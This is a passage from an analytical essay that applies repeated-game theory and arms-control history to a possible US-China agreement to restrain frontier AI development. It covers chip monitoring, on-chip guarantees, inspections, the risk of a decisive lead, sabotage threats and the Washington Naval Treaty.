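When monitoring is poor, only very patient states can cooperate, and they gain little from it. With a discount factor of 0.95 the agreement can hold, but false alarms end it so early that each state's payoff averages only 2.21 per period, compared with 2 from racing throughout. If the states add a second, independent monitoring system and act only when both alarms sound, they miss more cheating but act on far fewer false alarms, so less patient states can cooperate.

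The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter showed how limited punishment can deter cheating despite false alarms in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). They studied firms that agree to limit output but can see only the market price. A low price might mean that a firm is secretly overproducing, or only that customers are buying less. In their model, the firms respond to a price below a set level with a price war of fixed length, then go back to limiting output. No firm in the model cheats, and the firms can work this out, but they still have to fight the price war because cheating would otherwise be profitable.

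The same rule suits the racing game. With good monitoring and a discount factor of 0.9, two periods of racing after each alarm are enough to deter cheating. Each state then averages 2.92, compared with 2.69 under grim trigger. But a shorter punishment still fails when monitoring is very poor, because *d* must be more than twice *e*. Governments might find the rule hard to follow, since they would have to race against a rival that had probably done nothing wrong.

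States face more kinds of uncertainty than firms watching a price. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, list four complications: deliberate misrepresentation, imperfect intelligence, problems of interpretation and problems of control. Control is likely to be a serious problem for AI. A laboratory might break the rules without its government's knowledge, and the rival government would see the same evidence as if the breach had been official policy. Smuggled chips create similar confusion, because a government may not know how many its own companies have. Downs and Rocke's later book, *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (1990), examines how rivals can restrain an arms race when their information about each other is unreliable.

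### How far patience can make up for poor information

Patient players can cooperate with worse monitoring than impatient ones, but only up to a point. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, proved that in any equilibrium of a repeated game with imperfect monitoring,

gain from cheating ≤ √( *δ*/(1 − *δ*) × detectability × variance of payoffs )

The gain is how much a player could add to its payoff in an average period by cheating, and the variance is how much its payoff varies during the game. *Detectability* measures how much cheating would change the signals. For the alarm above, it is (*d* − *e*)² / (*e*(1 − *e*)), which is about 15 for good monitoring and 0.6 for poor monitoring.

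One of their examples is close to the racing game with 2 subtracted from every payoff. Mutual cooperation is worth 1, mutual defection 0, and cheating a cooperator 2. Each player's action produces a signal that is right with a fixed probability. If the discount factor is 0.9 and signals are right 90% of the time, the bound allows an average payoff of 0.997, almost the same as under full cooperation. That payoff falls to 0.87 when signals are right 60% of the time, and to 0.5 at 55%.

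The bound applies even if a neutral mediator collects every signal and privately advises each player. An international inspectorate could therefore help by gathering better information, but it could not make up for poor information by changing how it is shared. More frequent reports do not help either if each contains proportionately less information. Halving the time between reports halves the discounting between them, but the states are no better off if it also halves the information in each report.

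### The longest delay that pacing can survive

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* shows how delayed detection can give a cheating firm a permanent lead. Fudenberg and Koh extend their model, in which two firms either race or keep pace with safety research, by supposing that each firm develops AI models internally and releases them after a fixed lag. An AI model affects profits and the risk of disaster only after release, and the rival cannot see it before then. A firm that cheats can therefore race for the whole lag before its rival responds. It then keeps its lead permanently, because both firms race at the same speed from then on.

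The detection lag matters only when the effective hazard lies between the model's two cutoffs. In that range, pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag does not exceed a maximum. When the hazard is lower, joint pacing is impossible whatever the lag, and when it is higher, racing is too dangerous even for a firm that nobody is watching.

The earlier example, with *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, has cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. For a constant hazard *h* and a lag *L*, Fudenberg and Koh's formula for the value of cheating becomes

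1/(1.5 + *h*) − exp(−(1.5 + *h*)*L*) × [1/(1.5 + *h*) − 1/(2 + *h*)]

Pacing has a value of 0.4. Cheating has the same value when the detection lag is about 0.61 time units if the hazard is 0.9, or about 0.09 if the hazard is 0.6. The time unit has no fixed length in months or years, so only the comparison between these lags is meaningful. Lowering the hazard by a third cuts the longest tolerable lag to about a seventh of its length. Rivals who are only moderately worried about disaster therefore need much faster monitoring than rivals who are very worried.

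### When faster detection tempts each side to wait

Faster detection can also do harm. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can stop developing a dangerous technology but cannot start again. Disaster can occur only while the more advanced firm is still developing it, so the danger ends once both have stopped. Each firm learns that the other has stopped after a random delay, and each fears that the other may be a type that never stops.

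The firms can cooperate in two ways. They can stop together on an agreed date, or one can stop first and trust the other to follow when it learns of this. Fast news helps a firm that stops first, because its rival follows sooner. But it also makes the agreed date harder to keep, because each firm is tempted to carry on until it has confirmed that the other stopped, and it loses little by waiting when news travels fast.

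In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, each firm sees about an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. If news takes more than about 2.3 time units to arrive on average, the firms can stop together, although racing until disaster is also an equilibrium. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3, the temptation to wait rules out an agreed date and stopping first is still too risky, so the only equilibrium is to race until disaster. If it takes less than 0.56, stopping first is worth the risk. The middle range disappears if each firm instead sees more than about a 12% chance.

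The result depends on firms being unable to restart once they stop. A firm that could restart would lose less if it stopped on the agreed date and its rival did not. The warning therefore applies best to steps that are hard to undo, such as destroying chips. Two governments that trust each other very little might do better to let one take such a step first, or to divide it into smaller steps.

### What outsiders can see of AI

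Large data centres are the easiest part of AI to observe. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia is about eight times that size. Smaller sites are harder to find because they look more like ordinary buildings, and there are many more buildings to check. DeepSeek's cluster for V3 was about a fifth of the 10-megawatt threshold.

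Records help fill the gap. Of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but it could place only 15% of the total in particular buildings. It searched only for large sites and used public sources, so an intelligence agency should do better. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

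New chips are easier to track than existing ones. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If inspectors tracked every chip from the factory onwards, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether this is technically possible. It would be much harder politically, because China would have to open the factories it built to escape American control.

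Inspectors can know where chips are without knowing what they are used for. Measurements of power use and network traffic can show that a data centre is busy, and inspectors could rerun parts of a declared training run to see whether the results match. But the amount of compute is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same chips, and some models gain new abilities by computing for longer when they answer, without new training.

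Algorithmic research is very hard to detect. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. The problem is less severe than this suggests because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers at the frontier eventually need more compute. Scher also estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, few enough to interview.

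Some of those people might also report a secret project. Scher suggests offering whistleblowers and their families asylum, as well as rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. This would work less well as AI systems take over research, because a copied program is much harder to find than a person, and the offer of asylum for family members would not apply to it.

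### Guarantees built into chips

Monitoring could also be built into the hardware. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a design called FlexHEG, which puts a second processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure with each AI chip. The second processor could let outsiders verify what the chip had been doing, or block forbidden work. If the two rivals did not trust a common design, each could supply its own processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors gave conflicting results.

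Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask whether an agreement based on such chips would last. Mutual restraint is worth 1 to each state, winning a race is worth 1.5, and losing or catastrophe is worth 0. A race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. A state that cheats first and then has a probability *w* of winning can expect 1.5 × 0.9 × *w*, which is less than the 1 it would get from mutual restraint if *w* is below 0.74.

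Detection matters because it determines *w*. If two states are equals and the other side notices at once and starts racing too, *w* should stay near one half, well below the limit. But if winning is worth 2, the limit drops to 0.56, and even a short delay in detection could be too long. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their result is sensitive to the value of winning, which they chose by judgement. At their original values, a state that already had an 80% chance of winning could expect 1.08 from the race and would refuse to join the agreement, however good the monitoring.

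The chips would also need protection from tampering in the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing one in every thousand finished devices. If a state slipped 1,000 compromised chips into production, the tests would have a 63% chance of including at least one. The chance would be about 87% for 2,048 chips, the number DeepSeek used for V3, but less than 10% for 100. Sampling is therefore much better at preventing a secret training run than the theft of a finished model, for which one compromised chip might be enough.

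Inspectors would still have to find and count chips made before the scheme began, because those chips would lack the second processor. A flaw in the shared software could also let one state unlock its own chips while its rival's stayed locked, giving that state a larger advantage than it could get without the scheme. Chips that only report what they do avoid this danger, because the rival can start racing as soon as it learns of the breach.

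### Inspectors and resident evaluators

On-site inspection by human inspectors needs no new technology. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), it is usable now, although it takes many people and cannot be continuous. The most demanding audits are not yet feasible. These would combine short-notice visits with destructive tests of sample chips and constant monitoring for deception.

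Some lighter verification methods come from export-control enforcement. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video inspections, which are intrusive mainly during setup, and random requests to return a chip at short notice, which would show whether the buyer still has it. These methods help establish where chips are but reveal little about what they compute.

Keeping inspectors permanently at a site avoids the gaps between visits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher includes a similar arrangement for AI laboratories among 28 possible methods. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside a company could shorten or even remove the delay before others discover its internal progress. They give the example of METR, an American non-profit that in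 May 2026 published a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally.

Resident evaluators come closest of these methods to solving the problem of hidden models, because they can see a model before its release. But an evaluator chosen by American companies mainly reassures other American companies. Beijing would have little reason to rely on its reports and would want its own people inside American laboratories, as Washington would want its own inside Chinese ones. Each government would then be letting its rival into some of its country's most valuable workplaces.

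### What inspection gives away

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle to limiting arms is that inspections expose a state's weaknesses. A state could dispel fear of secret cheating by opening its territory to inspectors, so that fear cannot be the whole explanation. In the paper's model, if inspectors learned only whether the state was complying, the two sides could always reach a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. In reality inspectors also learn where the state is weak, so they must see enough to deter cheating but not so much that their own government would rather break the deal and exploit what they have found.

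A version of the racing game shows how these two requirements can conflict. Suppose both states have a discount factor of 0.6, false alarms never happen, and A inspects B. By the formula for alarms, A must have at least a two-thirds chance of catching B in each period that B cheats. Suppose also that what A's inspectors learn would raise A's payoff in a later race above 2, while B's payoff in that race would stay at 2. A will keep the agreement only if its payoff from the race is no higher than 2⅓. If inspectors cannot reach a two-thirds chance of catching B without learning enough to raise A's race payoff to 2.5, no level of inspection will satisfy both states. With a discount factor of 0.8, a 25% chance of catching B would be enough, and A would keep the agreement even if its race payoff rose to 2.75.

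Iraq is one of Coe and Vaynman's main cases. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Iraq's belief that the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies could not see enough from outside to know that the programmes had stopped. Iraq had hidden weapons work before, so they presumed it was doing so again, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman's formal model leaves out false alarms like this one. It assumes that inspectors can miss cheating but never wrongly report it, so the trade-off may be even harsher than the model implies.

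Data centres have the features that make the trade-off severe. The military and civilian uses that Vaynman and Volpe found hard to tell apart would run in the same building. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that the same cluster may run commercial products, permitted research and intelligence work. An inspector who checked the size of a training run could also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organises its work.

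Better technology does not necessarily help, as *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) had already argued about satellites and AI. Software that can detect a forbidden training run from records of power use can also use them to work out a laboratory's schedule. Daley expects a vicious circle in which a state that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, the restrictions leave doubt about its compliance, and opponents of the agreement cite that doubt to demand more access.

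Engineers might be able to ease the trade-off by separating evidence of compliance from other information. A chip could use cryptography to prove how much computing it had done without revealing the details. Scher suggests that an AI system could read a laboratory's code and report to inspectors only whether the code broke the rules, if both sides trusted the system and neither could trick it. Daley adds that the inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that the methods would work across a whole inspection system against a determined government.

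Some scholars doubt that exposure is the main obstacle. Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, on which Daley draws, treats "adequate" verification as a political judgement. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Science could not settle the matter, because no number of inspections would have removed all doubt. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the more basic point that two governments must be open to a deal before the details of verification can matter. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic critics have so much influence because the trade-off between thorough inspections and the host's security is severe. Without that trade-off, the critics would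 have little to object to.

Both explanations probably apply to the United States and China. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, inspection should do less harm to the United States than to China, because outsiders already know a good deal about a country with a free press and privately owned sites. But the American laboratories have more valuable secrets to lose, and the Department of War uses their models. Neither government could easily allow the access it would want from the other.

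Daley therefore considers a more modest agreement, in which each side could still carry out training runs above a certain size but would have to declare them and allow monitoring. Monitors would mainly need to watch large clusters, which are the easiest to see, and an undeclared run would matter less than a breach of a strict limit. Monitors would still have to find undeclared runs quickly, because a government that discovers one after the developer has finished and copied the model is too late to respond. Daley thinks such an agreement is plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to become permanent. Otherwise, the side in front would gain more from secrecy than from warning of the other side's runs.

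## Whether the future cost of cheating is large enough

Detecting a breach deters cheating only if the cheater then loses something. A state's expected loss depends on how severe the punishment is and how much the state cares about the years when it would be punished. Those years count for less if the agreement might collapse anyway. A cheater would face no punishment if it gained a decisive lead, an advantage so large that its rival could no longer retaliate or catch up.

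### How long an agreement is likely to last

Suppose a government gives next year's payoff a weight of 0.95, and there is a 10% chance each year that the agreement lapses for reasons unrelated to cheating. After a lapse, both states race, however well they behaved before. The discount factor that matters for cheating is then 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855. This is well above one half, but the margin depends on how well each side can monitor the other.

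| Monitoring | Discount factor needed | Highest yearly chance of a lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals every breach after one year | 0.50 | 47% |
| Reveals every breach after four years | 0.84 | 11% |
| Catches half of all breaches, with a 20% chance of a false alarm | 0.91 | 4% |

Either side can end the agreement. If each government has an independent 10% chance of abandoning it in any year, the agreement has an 81% chance of surviving the year, and the discount factor falls to 0.77. Beijing's incentive to comply therefore depends partly on American politics.

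In the United States, much of the risk comes at known dates. If each new presidential term brings a one-in-three chance that the president drops the agreement, the risk averages about 10% a year, but nearly all of it falls at the inauguration. A state that cheats in the last year of a term therefore has less future cooperation to lose. With the standard payoffs and detection after one year, restraint still holds in that year if both sides see at least a 23% chance that the next administration will keep the agreement. Below that, both race in the last year, and restraint in the earlier years is liable to unravel too. China has had no limit on presidential terms since 2018, so a change of leader there has no fixed date, but it could still change policy.

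Policy can also change without a new leader, as it did when the Trump administration reversed itself on chip sales to China in 2025. A Chinese official who judged American promises by this record would expect a lapse more often than once in ten years. A negotiated agreement might last longer than a licensing rule, because a government that dropped it would also lose the other side's restraint.

### When cheating could win the race for good

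The calculations so far assume that a cheater still faces a rival able to respond. Suppose instead that if A races for one period while B holds back, A has a probability *q* of winning outright before B can answer. Winning is worth 10 in every later period. If A doesn't win, both race from then on and A gets 2. Restraint is at least as good for A when

3 / (1 − *δ*) ≥ 4 + *δ*(10*q* + 2(1 − *q*)) / (1 − *δ*)

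Multiplying both sides by (1 − *δ*) and collecting terms gives 8*qδ* ≤ 2*δ* − 1, so

*q* ≤ (2*δ* − 1) / (8*δ*)

At a discount factor of 0.9, *q* can be at most 0.11 for restraint to hold. This limit rises only to 0.125 as the discount factor approaches 1. Above 0.125, even a very patient state would cheat, because it compares a steady 3 from restraint with a gamble that averages more than 3. More patient states give more weight to future punishment, which normally favours restraint, but here they also give more weight to the prize.

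The limit is sensitive to the value of winning.

| Value of winning, per period | Highest *q* at a discount factor of 0.9 | Highest *q* at any discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30% | 33% |
| 10 | 11% | 12.5% |
| 20 | 4.9% | 5.6% |

These figures assume that two states racing openly stay level. If an open race instead ended with one state getting 10 per period and the other 0, two equal rivals would each expect 5 per period from racing, compared with 3 from mutual restraint. They would then be in deadlock unless the race carried at least a 40% risk of ruining both.

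The standard folk theorem describes a game that repeats unchanged, but an outright win ends the game and leaves the loser with nothing to threaten. The political scientist James Fearon illustrates this in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Fearon argues that no amount of repetition makes cooperation possible between them, since the one who trusts wrongly may not survive to the next round. But the calculation for the racing game suggests that the threat of punishment can still deter cheating if the chance of elimination is small enough.

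Fearon doubts that wars often happen because striking first is so valuable that no settlement could last. He notes that leaders did not reason this way even in July 1914. He thinks first-strike advantages more often raise the risk of war by leaving fewer bargains that both sides would keep.

### Promises that a stronger state would not keep

A state that expects to fall behind also has to consider the bargains it will be offered later. In Fearon's model of preventive war, states A and B dispute something worth 1 a year. Each year A proposes a division, and B either accepts it or fights. The winner of a war decides the division permanently.

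Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, a war would reduce B's payoff by 1, and each side has an even chance of winning this year. B can expect 4 from fighting now, which is half of a total prize of 10, minus the 1 lost to war. Next year A's chance of winning will rise to 80% and stay there. Fighting will then be worth only 1 to B, so A will offer B no more than that. Even if A gives B everything this year, peace is worth only 1.9 to B, so B attacks. If A's chance rose only to 55%, peace could be worth 4.15 to B, and B would have no reason to attack.

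A would promise B better terms to avoid the war, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger. Both states know this, and neither is mistaken about the other's motives. B fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, not a later attack. This distinguishes Fearon's problem from a security dilemma, in which uncertainty about motives drives the conflict and reassurance can help.

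Fearon sees this reasoning in Germany before 1914. German leaders expected Russian military power to keep growing, and they worried about what a stronger Russia would demand in the Balkans. Russia could have promised not to push so hard that it endangered Austria-Hungary, but the promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Fearon claims only that this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself.

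*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) traces several kinds of war to large and rapid shifts in power. One kind arises when states bargain over something that affects their future strength, as Israel and its neighbours did over the Golan Heights in 1967. Advanced chips also affect future strength, so offering them to China in return for restraint would be risky. In Powell's account, the state that stands to lose power acts early, using its strength to secure a better payoff while it still can.

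Either country could fear decline. If American laboratories were about to pull far ahead, China would have a reason to act before they did. If a pause let China catch up, Washington might prefer to end the pause while the United States still had the advantage. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the first situation and concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war in the period before one state develops superintelligence.

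Fearon mentions a way out, which is for a rising state to give up some of the sources of its new strength so that its rival has less to fear. European powers did something similar when they allowed one another compensating gains after one of them won territory. Sharing AI models or access to compute could serve the same purpose if the leader did so before the gap became too wide.

### Evidence for and against a decisive lead

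The main argument for expecting a decisive lead is that AI could speed up AI research. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of copies of an AI researcher design their successors without human help. If this made progress ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into one year. The paper distinguishes two advantages that might follow. The lesser would let a state subdue its rivals, though it would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. Under the greater, a "strategic monopoly", even nuclear weapons would no longer protect those rivals.

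The best evidence that AI has begun to accelerate its own development comes from METR, an American evaluator whose staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

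The size of the effect is uncertain. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other laboratories' models. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

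Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling means more than it seems to. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her argument has three steps:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms as well as more training compute. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they must improve roughly two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
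2. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If compute and labour matter about equally, the speed-up in labour must be roughly the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But her calculation also gives a reason for caution, since a tenfold gain in labour has only doubled progress. Limits on compute and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas have offset the rest of the gain, and they might continue to do so.

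A rival could find the acceleration hard to see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could conclude that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration becomes clear only to someone who also considers the models Anthropic uses internally. An outside government could therefore notice a growing lead too late to respond.

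If Chinese models trail by seven months and the pace of American progress doubles while China's stays the same, the gap after a year would be 19 months of progress at the old pace. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to doubt that even a gap this large would be decisive. A state might need to be many steps ahead, and no single advance may be enough. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, drawing on the history of general-purpose technologies, think a country is unlikely to turn better AI into military dominance quickly, since armies also need large numbers of weapons. Factories and robots may not improve as fast as software.

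Rivals can also catch up more cheaply than leaders can advance, by training on a leader's outputs or stealing its models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, of which only the highest protects against the most determined attacks by well-resourced states. AI companies generally reach the second or third. A state that set off an explosive acceleration might also lose control of its AI, and then no government would hold the lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also cite the philosopher David Thorstad's sceptical analysis of such accelerations, though others have replied to it.

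The evidence suggests that a decisive win within a few months of cheating is unlikely. The cheater would still have to turn a better model into better weapons, and those weapons would have to defeat a nuclear power whose submarines and mobile launchers are hard to find. But the limit for *q* in the main example is only about 12%. An official who took Cotra's extrapolation at face value could easily put the chance higher than that, and so could a rival official who feared losing. If AI research keeps accelerating, the estimate both governments use will probably rise.

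### Why a penalty must depend on conduct

US export controls already do heavy harm to China's AI developers. Suppose they lower China's payoff by 1 per period, and Washington keeps them in place whatever China does. China then gets 2 from mutual restraint, 3 from racing alone and 1 from mutual racing. Cheating still gains it 1 at once and loses it 1 in each later period, so the lowest discount factor that sustains restraint is still one half, and the controls give China no new reason to hold back.

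If Washington instead imposes the same controls only after a breach, mutual restraint is worth 3 to China, racing alone 4, and the punishment 1. The threshold falls to (4 − 3) / (4 − 1), or one third. Washington could get the same effect by lifting existing controls for as long as China showed restraint. In either case, China has an incentive to show restraint because its own conduct determines whether it faces the controls.

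Permanent controls may still be useful because they limit China's compute, which lowers the chance that China could win outright by cheating. But they don't lower the chance that the United States could do the same, and may raise it, so they could make Washington's promise of restraint less believable.

Under current American policy, if Washington stopped granting chip export licences, Chinese officials could not easily tell whether it was responding to something China had done. The conditions for selling the H200 do not depend on how fast China develops AI, and Washington has often changed its licensing policy for commercial or diplomatic reasons. For withholding licences to work as a punishment, Washington would have to say beforehand which conduct would lead it to withhold them and which would lead it to grant them again.

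The main possible responses to a breach differ in what they cost each side.

| Response | What the cheater loses | What the punisher risks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resumed racing | The benefits of mutual restraint | The same loss, and greater danger of an accident | Too slow if the cheater is already far ahead |
| Trade measures | Income and vital supplies | Lost trade and retaliation | Both sides soon want a settlement |
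| Tighter chip licences | Compute for its next models | Lost sales, and leverage if the rival builds its own chips | Works mainly against China, and less as its own output grows |
| Sabotage | The forbidden project itself | Escalation, possibly to war | Depends on shared beliefs about where the limits are |

If each side has kept its ability to race, resumed racing is the most credible of these, because neither side gains by holding back alone.

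Trade measures can add to the punishment. If they lower a cheater's payoff after a breach from 2 to 1, the highest tolerable *q* at a discount factor of 0.9 rises from 11% to 21%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest severe economic sanctions as a baseline for enforcing an AI agreement. They acknowledge that concrete proposals for enforcement are scarce, and think penalties would have to be very strong and perhaps apply even to small violations. Trade measures can also work quickly. After China threatened mineral supplies in October 2025, Washington suspended its new ownership rule within weeks.

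### Punishments that hurt the punisher

The episode also shows why such measures rarely last. The ownership rule and the threat to mineral supplies hurt both economies, so both governments wanted a deal and soon made one.

A threat can be subgame-perfect, meaning that neither player gains by abandoning it alone, and still be doubtful because both would gain by abandoning it together. Suppose A races once and both states then race as punishment. Each gets 2 per round, but each could get 3 if they agreed to forget the breach. If A expects B to agree at once, cheating brings it 4 and then 3 in every later round, which is better than the steady 3 from restraint. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) shows that in many games the prospect of such talks reduces how much cooperation players can sustain.

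Players can avoid the problem by choosing a punishment that benefits the injured side. Suppose that after racing once, A must hold back for one period while B races, and then both return to restraint. A gets 0 in that period and B gets 4, so B has no reason to let A off. If A refuses and races instead, it gets 2 now but faces the same penalty next period, so it accepts the penalty if its discount factor is at least two-thirds. In *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989), Eric van Damme studied cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma when punishments must not harm both players. Farrell and Maskin generalised his results in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989). In *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* (1989), Evans and Maskin proved that in almost any two-player game, sufficiently patient players can reach an efficient outcome that meets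 a version of this condition.

For AI, a penalty of this kind would require the cheater to stop development while its rival caught up, or to hand over compute. The rival would gladly insist on this, but the cheater would comply only if it still valued the agreement more than the lead it had just gained.

Distrust may make forgiveness less tempting than these models suggest, because B would not accept A's offer to start afresh if it expected A to cheat again. In *Reneging and Renegotiation*, players tend to disbelieve the promises of someone who has cheated before, and in some games this distrust allows much more cooperation.

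Companies add to the pressure to forgive cheating. Withdrawing chip licences as punishment would cost Nvidia sales and Washington the tariff revenue from them.

Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens (2023), in *The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace*, combine the problem of renegotiation with that of a decisive win. In their model, states compete repeatedly for resources whose value varies at random, and each can invest in a technology that would eliminate its rival. Long-lasting disarmed peace is rare in the model, even though the states can negotiate and never settle for an equilibrium when another would be better for both.

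Successful diplomacy makes disarmament harder, because states that always reach the best available deal cannot threaten each other with a bad one. The option of eliminating the rival makes it harder still. Varying stakes can also undermine restraint. In the racing game, at a discount factor of 0.855, the future benefits of restraint are worth about 5.9 times the ordinary gain from cheating. In a rare year when the stakes are more than six times their usual size, perhaps because of a breakthrough, a state would cheat even though it expected the full punishment. Caro-Burnett and colleagues thus offer an explanation for the historical cycles of peace, arms races and war that doesn't require leaders to make mistakes.

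### Threatened sabotage

If a cheater might win outright, its rival needs a response that works before that happens. Hendrycks and colleagues propose *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), named after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to disable the project. Their options range from spying and covert interference to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres.

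In the racing game, sabotage directly lowers *q*. If a cheater would otherwise have a 30% chance of winning, its rival must be able to stop at least 63% of such attempts to bring *q* below the limit of 11%. Hendrycks and colleagues think large AI projects are so exposed to sabotage that something like MAIM already exists. They consider a voluntary moratorium implausible because armed forces want the capabilities it would ban, and they argue that states will break treaties not backed by the threat of force.

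Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last on its own. The two sides would need to agree on what each step in an escalation means, build data centres far from cities and avoid fortifying them. The superpowers accepted a similar vulnerability in 1972, when they limited defences against missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to separate destabilising projects from ordinary services, so that nobody attacks a data centre that is only running a public chatbot.

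*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how much states would need before they could deter each other by threatening to disrupt AI projects. They would need clear limits that they could monitor, a credible ability to disrupt a project, and the will to use it, perhaps repeatedly. Security at the leading projects would have to be strong enough to keep models from terrorists but weak enough for a rival state to observe the work and interfere with it. Governments might not develop the means in time.

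Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that MAIM's threat could last, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers train dangerous models without a few enormous data centres, leaving no obvious target. Cyber defences may also improve, perhaps with the help of AI, until missiles are the only threat left. A government that wrongly believed its rival was training a forbidden model at some site might then risk a nuclear war to stop it. They add that MAIM works only if leaders on both sides already believe in it, and the first leader to test the threat may not. They still think it deserves study, because it might give safety research more time and because an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war.

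If a state expects sabotage even when it keeps to the limits, the threat of sabotage gives it no reason to comply and a strong reason to hide its work. Yet each government would have to prepare its means of attack while the other was still complying. Chinese officials who found American code in a data centre's cooling system could not tell whether it was there to enforce a pause or to help start a war, and American officials would have the same trouble with Chinese code.

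## What rivals have agreed in practice, from naval treaties to the US-China AI talks

In the twentieth century, rival states agreed to limit battleships, missiles and biological weapons, although no authority could enforce the terms. Some agreements held for decades, but the Soviet Union cheated on the biological weapons ban from the start. This history is a rough test of the four conditions for lasting restraint: both sides prefer restraint to a race, can detect cheating in time, care enough about the future, and can credibly threaten to punish a breach.

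### Battleships

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which capped the total tonnage of their battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The signatories scrapped dozens of ships and largely stopped building new battleships for ten years.

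All five governments wanted to spend less on their navies. Japan's navy alone took nearly a third of the national budget. Japan asked for 70% of the American tonnage and settled for 60%, partly because American codebreakers were reading its telegrams and knew that its delegates would accept the lower figure.

The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty had no inspectors and hardly needed them for battleships, which took years to build in shipyards that diplomats and journalists could watch. Rivals would have seen a breach long before the ship could fight. Smaller violations were harder to spot. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons, and several Japanese cruisers turned out to be well over that. It set no limit on the number of cruisers, so the navies competed to build them until the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to a limit in 1930.

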